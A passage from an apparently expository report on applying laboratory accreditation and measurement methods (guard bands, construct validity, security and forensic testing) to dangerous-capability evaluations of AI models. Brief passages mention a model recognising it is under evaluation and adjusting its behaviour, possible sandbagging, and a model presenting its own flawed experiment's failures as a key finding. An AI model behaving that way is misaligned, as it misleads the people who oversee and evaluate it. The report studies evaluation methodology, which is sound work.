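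Combining tests is an easier way to raise the likelihood ratio. When two tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two negative results at 9.5 each would give about 90, or "moderate support". Two evaluations that share a scaffold are not independent, so the second negative result adds little evidence.

### Decision rules and guard bands

Many capability tests produce a score that a developer compares with a threshold. In the running example, a model counts as dangerous if it solves at least 60 of 100 security tasks. A new model solves 52, with an expanded uncertainty of 11 points for tasks like these under the stated protocol. The standard uncertainty is half that, 5.5 points.

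The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, the body responsible for the GUM, shows how to calculate the probability that an item meets a limit (JCGM, 2012). If the uncertainty has a bell-shaped distribution, one divides the distance to the limit by the standard uncertainty:

(60 − 52) ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.45

Under a normal distribution, this corresponds to a 93% probability that the model is below the threshold. The developer's claim therefore has about a 7% chance of being false, not counting the possibility that better elicitation would have raised the score.

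The simplest decision rule, simple acceptance, only compares the score with the threshold. A model that scored 59.9 would pass, despite an almost 50% chance of really being above the limit. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains that simple acceptance is not a valid decision rule on its own. Users normally also cap the uncertainty. JCGM gives the example of measuring instruments, where the expanded uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed.

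A guard band is a safety margin between the official limit and the limit that the laboratory applies. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) lists common widths as multiples of the expanded uncertainty, U. Applied to the threshold of 60, with U at 11 points, they give:

| Guard band | Score must be below | Greatest risk that a model that passes is really above the threshold |
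|---|---|---|
| None (simple acceptance) | 60 | 50% |
| 0.83 U | 50.9 | 5% |
| U | 49 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 43.5 | 0.16% |

The model that scored 52 passes under the first rule and fails under the other three. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before testing, since otherwise they could choose the rule that gives the result they want.

The rule can include outcomes between pass and fail. With a guard band of U, a laboratory can call a score below 49 a pass, 49 to 60 a conditional pass, 60 to 71 a conditional fail, and anything higher a fail. Eurachem/CITAC similarly allows laboratories to call a yes-or-no result "inconclusive" and investigate further. The model at 52 would get a conditional pass, which could require the developer to pay for more tasks or more elicitation before release.

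A guard band makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely, so its direction depends on which error is worse. Anti-doping laboratories report a banned substance only if the reading exceeds the threshold by a margin, which protects athletes from false accusations. Blood services need tests that miss almost no infections, even if that means discarding some healthy blood. Dangerous-capability testing is more like blood screening, because releasing a dangerous model by mistake could do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

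ILAC leaves the choice of rule to the recipient of the result, reasoning that the recipient bears the risk of a wrong decision. This reasoning fails when a developer commissions a test of its own model, because the developer receives the report but the people the model might harm bear much of the risk. A regulator could deal with this by prescribing the rule, which accredited laboratories would then have to follow.

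The guard bands in the table do not allow for weak elicitation. In the earlier uncertainty example, correcting for a small token budget added 12 points to the score and left an expanded uncertainty of 17 points. If the same figures applied here, an evaluator would need a score below

60 − 12 − 17 = 31

to claim that the model stays below the threshold with that budget. A developer can also build the margin into the threshold itself, for example by treating 31 instead of 60 as the warning level. ILAC describes test standards that allow for typical uncertainty in this way. The developer should then say so, or an evaluator might subtract the margin a second time.

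### Safety cases that argue from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One way to make this argument for an AI model is to show that it cannot cause the harm in question. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used".

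No finite set of tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. That claim is about the most any possible user could get the model to do, and tests can only set a lower limit on that maximum. Zero successes in 300 attempts supports a claim about one protocol, and a good record on positive controls supports a somewhat broader claim about protocols of similar quality.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist for checking arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Under the checklist, developers should lower their confidence if comparable evaluation methods have been found to under-elicit a capability. They should also look for circular evidence, which arises when someone designs an evaluation on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability it is meant to test for. Finally, they should consider whether a sophisticated attacker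 might have undisclosed AI tools.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case that it partly inherits from Google DeepMind. The inherited part argues from inability, and several objections to it remain open:

- The model could recognise that it is under evaluation and adjust what it does.
- Two of the claims rest on the same evaluation method, so they do not confirm each other independently.
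- Scaffolding, tools and memory could give the model abilities that it lacked when evaluators tested it.

According to the paper, many of these objections would defeat a safety case that relied on inability alone. They matter less here because this case relies mainly on control, meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model is capable. The paper finds strong reasons to remove the inability argument altogether. That judgement applies to one safety case, and an inability argument may still work for a much weaker model.

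### When "not found" supports "not present"

Testing the model on easier tasks as well lets evaluators estimate how much weaker it would have to be. Eurachem/CITAC suggests this approach for tests whose detection rate depends on a quantity such as concentration. The laboratory tests items at several levels of that quantity and fits a logistic curve, the same kind of curve METR uses for time horizons.

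Suppose the dangerous tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours. A model solves half of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 1 each time the length doubles. Sixteen hours is six doublings away, so the predicted success rate is about 0.25%. Showing directly that the rate is this low would take about 1,200 attempts at 16-hour tasks, all of them failures. The prediction needs no attempts at 16-hour tasks, but it assumes that the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it does not for METR's tasks.

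Better elicitation can quickly use up such a margin. When AISI raised its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of the strongest models grew about sevenfold. The table shows the effect of the same gain on the model above and on a much weaker one that solves half of one-minute tasks.

| Length of task the model solves half the time | Predicted success on 16-hour tasks | After a sevenfold gain | Attacker's chance of success in 50 attempts after the gain |
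|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25% | 4% | 87% |
| 1 minute | 0.005% | 0.08% | 4% |

It is reasonable to conclude that the weaker model lacks the capability, provided that the tasks represent the threat and the model is not sandbagging, because even a large improvement in elicitation would leave an attacker with little chance of success. The same conclusion is not justified for the stronger model, although both models would probably fail all 50 attempts at the 16-hour tasks in the original test.

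## Does a validated test measure the capability it is named after?

A model that does very poorly on a set of dangerous tasks can be called safe only if those tasks represent the threat. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Construct validity is rarely a problem in lead testing, because the instrument counts lead ions and the laboratory reports the amount of lead. An evaluator that runs 100 computer-security problems usually wants to report something broader, such as "cyber capability". The score could be precise and reproducible but still poorly predict whether the model could break into a hospital's network.

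### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out construct validation for tests of traits such as anxiety. Psychologists can sometimes check a test against an outcome, such as whether workers who do well on a test with blocks also do well in the job. They can also define a complete set of items, such as all the words on a spelling list, and test a sample of them. Construct validation is for cases where nobody accepts an outcome or a set of items as fully defining the quality being tested.

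Cronbach and Meehl give an example in which test X has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) If psychologists use X only to predict sweating, that figure is all they need. If they claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to address rival explanations, such as academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of expected relationships a "nomological network", and Trochim's *The Nomological Network* traces "nomological" to the Greek for "lawful".

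In 1989, the American psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, rather than a property of the test itself. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. This became the dominant view, and the 1999 edition of the main American standards for educational and psychological testing takes a similar position.

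Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

Suppose a company chooses new staff by taking their temperature with an accurate thermometer. Messick would call the readings invalid for that use, while Borsboom and colleagues would call the thermometer a valid measure of temperature that the company has used foolishly.

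The three accounts lead to different questions about the 100 security problems. Cronbach and Meehl would ask whether scores rise and fall with other signs of hacking skill and not with unrelated abilities. Messick would require separate support for using a score as a warning that a model is dangerous and for using it as evidence that the model is safe. Borsboom and colleagues would ask whether models solve the problems because they have hacking skill.

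That causal question may be easier to study in AI models than in people, because an evaluator can copy a model. The evaluator could train one copy of an open-weight model on security material and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then give both the test. If only the first copy's score rose, that would support the causal claim, although the copy might only have learned the format of such puzzles. Reading the transcripts also helps, much as psychologists ask people how they reached their answers.

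Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations for construct validation, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### The case that laboratory validation is enough

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a method to be fit for its intended use, which can be read to include construct validity. If a regulator needs to know whether a model can attack company networks, a set of puzzles that doesn't reflect such attacks is not fit for that purpose, even if its scores are repeatable. On this reading, an evaluator that ignores construct validity has not validated its method.

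Several laboratory checks also closely resemble what psychologists do under other names.

| Psychologist's question | Psychologist's term | Nearest laboratory check |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | Convergent validity | Comparison with another validated method |
| Are they unrelated to tests of different abilities? | Discriminant validity | Selectivity |
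| Do the items cover all of the ability? | Content validity | Testing every type of sample in the method's scope |
| Do the scores predict what happens later, outside the test? | Predictive validity | None |

Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to explain construct validation. At first, people had only a vague notion of temperature, based on how hot things felt. They then found that a column of mercury rose when objects felt hotter, and that different observers agreed on its height. The thermometer also made nature look more orderly than touch did. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of particles too small to see, later explained why mercury expands when heated. By then, the thermometer was much more trustworthy than the human sense of heat that had first justified it.

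AI evaluators could follow the same path. They might start with security experts' rough judgements of which models are good at hacking, and build a test that broadly agrees with them. If the test gave more repeatable results than the experts and better predicted which models break into realistic networks, people would have good reason to trust it over the experts.

### The case that it is not

When chemists validate a test for lead, everyone already agrees on what lead is, and the chemists can buy it, weigh it and add a known amount to water. Toxicologists and legislators have decided that lead in drinking water matters and how much is too much, so an assessor only has to check that the method measures lead well enough to apply the legal limit.

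"Ability to help build a biological weapon" has no such agreed definition. The phrase leaves open who is being helped, with which steps, and how much difference the help has to make. An evaluator that writes "fit for assessing biological weapons risk" in its validation record has assumed an answer to the hardest part of the question. The validation clause requires the evaluator to record the performance it needed and the results it obtained, but these records give an assessor little basis for deciding whether the test questions have anything to do with weapons.

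The evaluator also cannot compare its test with an independent method that people already trust. It could use a second set of biology questions, but agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either one measures the capability it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl described a case where four tests and a psychiatrist's rating of the same trait all correlate. They concluded that all five assess some common factor, and that nobody has grounds for treating the psychiatrist's rating as the standard. In AI models, the common factor might be general ability, since a model that is better at one thing is often better at most others.

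Suppose an evaluator gives two biology tests and a mathematics test to 20 models, with these invented correlations:

| | Biology test 2 | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology test 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Biology test 2 | | 0.90 |

The 0.90 between the biology tests looks like strong support until one sees the mathematics column. The usual formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives the correlation that remains between the biology tests after allowing for mathematics:

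(0.90 − 0.88 × 0.90) ÷ √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.90²)) ≈ 0.52

With only 20 models, the 95% interval for this figure runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The two tests may share something specific to biology, but the evidence for this is weak, and what they share could be textbook knowledge rather than anything useful for making a weapon.

The history of temperature is also less encouraging for biology tests than for hacking tests. People could compare a thermometer with their sense of heat thousands of times a day. Real break-ins happen often enough that, in principle, they could provide a rough check on a hacking test. Biological attacks are so rare that there are almost none to compare a biology test's results with.

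People who apply metrology to psychological tests can reply that vague definitions also occur in other fields. In metrology they cause definitional uncertainty, and the remedy is to define the quantity more fully. An evaluator could replace "ability to help build a biological weapon" with "the increase in the share of biology students who complete a specified laboratory procedure within eight weeks when they have access to the model", which is a measurable quantity that laboratory methods would apply to. However, someone would still have to justify drawing conclusions about weapons from this quantity, and a narrower definition makes that inference larger.

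A validation exercise inside a laboratory could hardly supply that justification. 

### Whether a capability is a quantity at all

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychologists assume, without testing, that the attributes they study are quantities. If hacking ability is a bundle of separate skills, a single number for it may mean as little as a single number for a person's taste in music.

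Metrologists recognise properties that have no size, such as blood group. A, B, AB and O are different, but none is larger than another. Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues (2018), in *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences*, point out that the international vocabulary of metrology excludes such properties from measurement. Determining one is usually called "examination". Nordin and colleagues adapt metrologists' terms to examinations, including uncertainty, reproducibility and reference values, and people set some of these reference values by agreement. Examinations can therefore be carefully validated, provided that people agree on the categories.

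Capabilities are probably closer to a middle case, in which evaluators can rank models but cannot say how far apart they are. A protocol score is a real quantity, since it is a proportion of tasks, but the ability behind it may not be. If only the ranking is meaningful, a rise in score from 40 to 50 need not be the same improvement in ability as a rise from 50 to 60. A threshold of 60 is still usable, because evaluators only need to know which side of it a model is on.

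Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) argue in *Validity and Truth* that what it means for a test to measure something depends on the theory of measurement one adopts, and they examine three theories.

- **Fundamental measurement theory** requires numbers to mirror relations that people can observe, such as one rod being longer than another. If model A solves 30 problems that B can't, and B solves 28 that A can't, the observed relation is not a clear "better than".
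- **Classical test theory** works with a true score, the average that someone would get over many repetitions of the same test. A protocol score is almost exactly this, so the claim that a test measures its protocol score is true nearly by definition, and uninformative about hacking.
- **Latent variable theory** treats the attribute as a hidden cause of the answers. This is the only one of the three that makes "the test measures hacking ability" the kind of claim that evaluators usually intend, and it could easily be false.

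An evaluator can use classical test theory to validate a protocol's score thoroughly, while readers take the result as a claim about a hidden ability.

### What reviewers found in AI benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring what Matters* that the makers of AI benchmarks often leave these questions open. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for those that introduced a benchmark for language models. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, screening with an AI model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

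| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the thing they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions the papers gave to be contested. The 53.4% is generous, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. About 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, in which researchers use whatever questions are easy to get, and another 12.3% relied on it entirely. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic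 easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles awkward numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. On a question with two possible answers, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review covers academic benchmarks, not the private tests that government institutes and developers use for dangerous capabilities, which may be better or worse.

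Bean and colleagues recommend, much as a chemist might, that when a test requires answers in a strict format, evaluators test models on the format separately, so that they can distinguish formatting failures from failures of ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and away from what they wanted to know. It also asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest, which are three claims that need different evidence.

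### Two models that tie on one test and not on another

Epoch AI has twice compared its benchmark index with hand-graded work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the rubric they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

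In November their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, again roughly tied on the index, but Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra's hand grade, 65%, was 17 points lower. Using the index to predict how each pair would compare on Epoch's work would therefore have worked in October but not in November.

One explanation is that the index and the hand grades measure different things. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that require judgement, and benchmarks mostly contain clearly defined tasks. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that checks only whether the code ran would miss that mistake.

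Chance is another explanation. The October tasks fell into five categories. Suppose that the November ones did too, and that the gap between the two models varied from category to category with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is an assumed figure. The standard error of the average gap would be

15 ÷ √5 ≈ 6.7 points

With only five categories, a gap has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors, or 18.6 points, to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the 17-point gap would fall just short. The result is a good reason to doubt that the index alone can predict performance at work, but the size of the discrepancy remains uncertain.

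Hand grading is not a neutral standard either, because its results differ from those of other tests of valuable work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three more such tests, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

| Test | Tasks | Result |
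|---|---|---|
| Epoch's hand-graded tasks | Regular work at one research group | Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology | GPT-6.2 Astra first |
| GDPval | Job tasks from across the American economy | GPT-5.2 level with industry experts |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, such as architecture and video | GPT-5.5 as good as the professional on 6.3% of projects |

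In the last two rows, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index for GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company. The Remote Labor Index projects cover different skills from those in GDPval, and evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. Both tests could be sound, but a reader who took them as measures of "the ability to do paid work" would reach opposite conclusions about roughly the same generation of models, depending on which test they used.

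Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

### From a threat to a claim

An evaluator's argument can rely on evidence that laboratory validation doesn't supply, as in this example with invented figures. An evaluator worries that someone with a year of university biology could use a model to produce a dangerous pathogen. Specialists advise that such a person would usually fail at troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment went wrong. The evaluator therefore has virologists write 200 troubleshooting questions. The model answers 150 (75%) acceptably, while practising virologists average 40%. The evaluator reports that the model "provides expert-level assistance with biological weapons".

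| Link in the argument | What has to be true | Does laboratory validation test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to capability | Poor troubleshooting is what stops novices | No, it takes this for granted |
| Capability to questions | The 200 questions cover the problems novices meet | Partly, if the evaluator states the scope |
| Questions to answers | Refusals, leaked questions or a poor prompt did not distort the answers | Yes, for the stated protocol |
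| Answers to score | The grader marks as experts would | Yes |
| Score to claim | Good answers make novices more likely to succeed | No, it takes this for granted |

For the first link, suppose that a novice with only the internet has a 50% chance of getting past the troubleshooting problems and a 10% chance of mastering the hands-on laboratory work. The chance of doing both is 5%. A model that raises the first figure to 90% raises the overall chance to 9%. Even perfect troubleshooting advice could only raise it to 10%, because the novice would still have a 10% chance of mastering the hands-on work. If a second model gave equally good troubleshooting advice and also coached the novice through the hands-on work, raising the chance of mastering it to 30%, the overall chance would be 27%. The 200 questions can't distinguish between these two models, however many times the test is repeated.

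A human uplift study tests the last link directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with only what they would otherwise have, such as internet search, and compare how many in each group succeed at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. Carro and colleagues exclude such studies from their definition of capability evaluations because the studies treat the AI system's help as an intervention and measure its effect, usually on people.

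Suppose that 80 volunteers work in each group, and that 4 succeed without the model and 7 with it. The difference is 3.75 percentage points, with a standard error of

√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.0875 × 0.9125) ÷ 80) ≈ 4.0 points

The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +12 points, so the result is compatible with the model having no effect and with it tripling a novice's chances. The study would need about 630 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 9%. By comparison, the question test gives 75%, plus or minus about 6 points, and costs very little to repeat.

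Researchers can shrink the study by counting only how many volunteers get past the troubleshooting stage. Detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 90% takes only about 17 people per group. But the smaller study no longer tests whether troubleshooting is what stops novices, so the evaluator again relies on the specialists' opinion about the first link.

A high question score and a small uplift can both be correct, because volunteers may ask the model the wrong questions, misunderstand its answers or get stuck on the lab work. The uplift study may also understate the danger if volunteers are less determined than an attacker, and the stand-in procedure may be easier or harder than the real one. The study therefore also needs evidence that it measures the intended capability. Cronbach and Meehl quote the phrase "infinite frustration" to describe the result of checking every standard against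 a better one. They instead accepted several kinds of imperfect evidence and asked which explanation fits them all. Here that evidence might be the question scores, a modest uplift study, experts' review of the threat and transcripts of volunteers at work.

The evaluator can defend different claims with different parts of this evidence:

1. "The model answered 75% of these 200 virology questions acceptably under protocol 7." Laboratory validation supports this claim.
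2. "The model is better than practising virologists at troubleshooting." This also requires evidence that the questions are a fair sample of the problems virologists meet, and that the virologists who took the test had a proper chance to do well.
3. "The model would help a novice produce a pathogen." This requires an uplift study and a defensible account of what stops novices now.

Kalkar and colleagues would similarly limit a verifier's finding to the system, uses and conditions that the verifier examined. Evaluators should be just as careful when they name their tests. If they call a test "biological weapons capability", most readers will take the score as support for the third claim, even if the evaluators have evidence only for the first.

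## How have laboratories that test software and digital evidence met the same requirements?

Laboratories that test security products or recover evidence from phones also deal with software that changes every few months, and many of them hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. Security laboratories adapted mainly by reinterpreting the standard's terms. Forensic units had more trouble, and a 2016 review of American forensic science found that accredited laboratories were using methods whose error rates nobody had adequately measured.

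### Accrediting a security laboratory

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international framework for checking the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer states which security functions its product has, and a laboratory checks them using a common methodology divided into small steps called work units. Other laboratories test cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, against ISO/IEC 19790 or the American standard FIPS 140. In both cases the laboratory sends its report to a separate body, which decides whether to certify the product.

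ISO/IEC 17025 is too general to specify how such laboratories should work, so several organisations have written supplements. ISO (2021) issued a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, for Common Criteria laboratories, with a second part for cryptographic ones. Both parts add requirements under the clause numbers of ISO/IEC 17025. ISO confirmed the first part as current in 2025. *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives national accreditation bodies an interpretation to use for all accreditations issued or reviewed after 8 July 2025.

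These supplements have not removed every disagreement. Two years after the EU published its Common Criteria scheme, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, reported that its members still needed to harmonise how they accredit testing laboratories and define the laboratories' scopes. It held a workshop on this in April 2026, and ENISA is revising its requirements. Common Criteria dates from the 1990s, and AI evaluators have no shared criteria yet, so consistent accreditation for them is likely to take a long time.

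Accreditation bodies borrow much of the technical expertise they need. Under the Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for the Accreditation of Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2021), the council supplies the lead assessor and the national cybersecurity agency supplies at least one other. European Accreditation (2024) advises national accreditation bodies to use technical assessors whom the cybersecurity authority would also accept. An accreditation body whose staff have never tested a language model could make the same arrangement with a government AI institute.

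The rules on independence vary. ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs and CBs for the EUCC Scheme* (2024) notes that EU rules require separate, independent entities for testing and certification. For Common Criteria, ISO does not allow the evaluator to belong to the organisation that develops the product. The American rules for cryptographic laboratories let a company own the laboratory that tests its product, provided that the laboratory is organisationally independent. Most AI developers that test their own models would have to rely on a rule like the American one.

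### New meanings for calibration and traceability

The American rules come from the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which NIST runs. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) covers cryptographic laboratories. An older handbook (NIST, 2014), written for the previous edition of ISO/IEC 17025, covers Common Criteria laboratories. The table compares the interpretations in both handbooks with the lead test.

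| Term | Lead laboratory | Security laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Comparing the instrument with solutions of known lead content | Checking that a test tool is correct and suitable |
| Traceability | A chain of calibrations back to SI units | A link from each test to a requirement in the written standard |
| Reference item | A solution with a certified concentration | An input whose correct output is known |
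| Proficiency test | A sample with an assigned value | A product with planted faults, or a first evaluation under observation |

The Common Criteria handbook requires a laboratory to study each test tool in isolation to confirm that it correctly checks what it is supposed to check and does not alter the product. Cryptographic laboratories must also repeat the complete set of checks on a tool, known as regression testing, after every change, however small. If no reference implementation exists to compare the tool with, the laboratory must define its own procedure for verifying the tool and keep records of the results.

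Encryption suits this approach very well because the standard for an encryption algorithm specifies the exact output for a given key and message. A known-answer test feeds the module an input and compares the result with the required output bit by bit, so the reference value has no uncertainty. A module could pass by storing the published answers, so the American validation programme generates new inputs for each submission. AI evaluators write new problems for the same reason.

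Evaluators could use known answers to check the software around the model. For each of the 100 security problems, the author can write a script that breaks into the target and retrieves the hidden string. The evaluator runs all the scripts after every update to the scaffold or test machines. If only 97 succeed, three problems are broken. The evaluator can also send the grader a fixed set of old answers whose correct marks experts have agreed on. These checks take little effort and catch faults that would otherwise be mistaken for weakness in the model.

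The test environment can affect even a strict pass-or-fail check. ISO's specification for cryptographic laboratories (2021) gives the example of a slow network, which limits how many login requests a tester can send and may change the verdict on the login protection's strength. A low token budget affects a model's score on a hacking evaluation in much the same way.

Proficiency testing also works without a reference value. NVLAP can give a cryptographic laboratory a specially built product that violates the standard in one or more places, and the laboratory must find each fault and name the requirements it violates. Moore and colleagues also treat every report the laboratory later submits as a continuing proficiency test, and the laboratory can lose its accreditation if its reports are seriously deficient.

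Their general requirements on measurement uncertainty add nothing to ISO/IEC 17025. Where staff have to interpret what they observe, the laboratory needs procedures that make the analysis repeatable, reproducible and objective, but the handbook does not require the laboratory to estimate how often the interpretation is wrong. This approach is tolerable when a module's output either matches the specification or doesn't, but it would be a poor model for AI evaluators, whose results are proportions that vary from run to run.

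### When the result is a verdict

Many security tests depend on judgement. The Standards Council of Canada describes a range from tests with clearly defined results, such as measuring how often a fingerprint reader accepts the wrong person, to activities that may require "a great deal of interpretation", such as judging how robustly a product implements its security functions.

*A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) examines one accredited laboratory in Tunis, with which some of the researchers are affiliated. In one project, the laboratory checked a connected product against 41 applicable provisions of a European security standard. The draft assessment marked 40 as inconclusive and one as a fail. Reviewers then applied explicit rules for what evidence each verdict required and asked for missing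 documents. The final assessment had 38 passes, one fail and two inconclusive results.

Besides filling gaps, the review changed the one original fail to a pass. It also changed an inconclusive item to a fail, because the laboratory had wrongly treated a mandatory requirement as optional. The laboratory left two items inconclusive rather than force a verdict.

However, the drop in inconclusive verdicts does not show that more verdicts were correct, because a lax rule would also have turned inconclusive results into passes, and nobody independently checked the 37 that changed this way. The researchers present the figures as a description of one laboratory and do not claim that others would see the same improvement.

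The accreditation assessment of the same laboratory found that it had been judging comparisons with other laboratories by a formula meant for numbers. The normalised error, Eₙ, is

Eₙ = (difference between two results) ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ and U₂ are the expanded uncertainties. A pass has no expanded uncertainty, so the formula has nothing to work with. Counting how often two laboratories agree is the obvious substitute, but it can flatter them. If two laboratories each pass 38 of 41 provisions and choose the other three at random, they will agree on about 35 of the 41 by chance. An agreement of 37 would therefore be weak evidence that they apply the same standard. AI evaluators that mostly report "no dangerous capability" would face the same problem, and a comparison between them should include some models that ought to fail.

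### Specifying how hard the attacker tries

One part of a Common Criteria evaluation resembles dangerous-capability testing more closely. In the vulnerability assessment, the laboratory searches for ways to defeat the product. As with elicitation, a longer or more skilful search may find more. The methodology deals with this by defining the attacker. It gives points for the effort that an attack takes, as in this selection from version 3.1:

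| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to one day 0, up to one month 4, up to three months 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7 |

Suppose evaluators break a smart card in three weeks (4 points), using an expert (6), specialised equipment (4), and public information and unlimited access (0 each). The attack scores 14 points, which is in the "moderate" range of 14 to 19. The card can still claim to resist "enhanced-basic" attackers, the level below (10 to 13 points), but not moderate ones. If somebody later publishes a tool that lets a proficient non-expert do it in a day with a laptop, the attack scores 3 and the claim fails.

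AI evaluators could use a scale like this to describe the user whose ceiling they are estimating. But the points apply only to known attacks. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that chips made by Infineon generated encryption keys that an attacker could break with far less computation than their length implied. The flaw had been present since at least 2012. Some of the chips had Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates, and accredited laboratories had missed the flaw when they checked the products against a detailed specification. Tests of correct encryption and decryption would not have revealed it, because the keys worked normally.

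### Accrediting digital forensics

Digital forensics units recover messages, images and location records from phones and computers for use in court. The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, expected these units to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for recovering data from devices by October 2017. Many police units missed the date, and the regulator had no statutory power to make them comply. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 provided enforcement powers, and a statutory code took effect in October 2023. Courts may take a failure to follow the code into account. UKAS has separate accreditation guidance for work done at crime scenes and other sites.

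Practitioners objected mainly to the cost and the pace of change. Phone makers and app developers update their software constantly, and forensic tools have to be updated to match. For example, a unit that used four tools, each updated six times a year, would face 24 updates. Testing each update for three days would take 72 working days, or about a third of one employee's year. Small firms have few people to share this work. Critics also argued that a standard designed for routine tests is poorly suited to investigations, in which the examiner has to decide what to look for.

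Supporters replied that frequent changes make testing more necessary. In a 2011 murder trial in Florida, a forensic program reported that someone had visited a web page about chloroform 84 times. Its developer later found that the page had been visited only once. A test on a computer with a known browsing history could have exposed the error before the trial.

The regulator's guidance on validation also reduces the burden. A unit has to validate its method for its own use, which may not require testing every function of a commercial tool. If it adopts a method that others have validated, it only has to verify that method. If verifying each of the 24 updates took half a day, the yearly total would fall from 72 days to 12, although somebody would still have to do the full tests and share them.

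NIST has long run a programme that tests forensic tools on prepared data, and in 2022 it reviewed the scientific basis of digital investigation. It concluded that the techniques rest on sound computer science and that their main limitation is the speed of change. Digital forensics has an advantage in validation because a tester can put 500 known messages on a phone and count how many the tool recovers.

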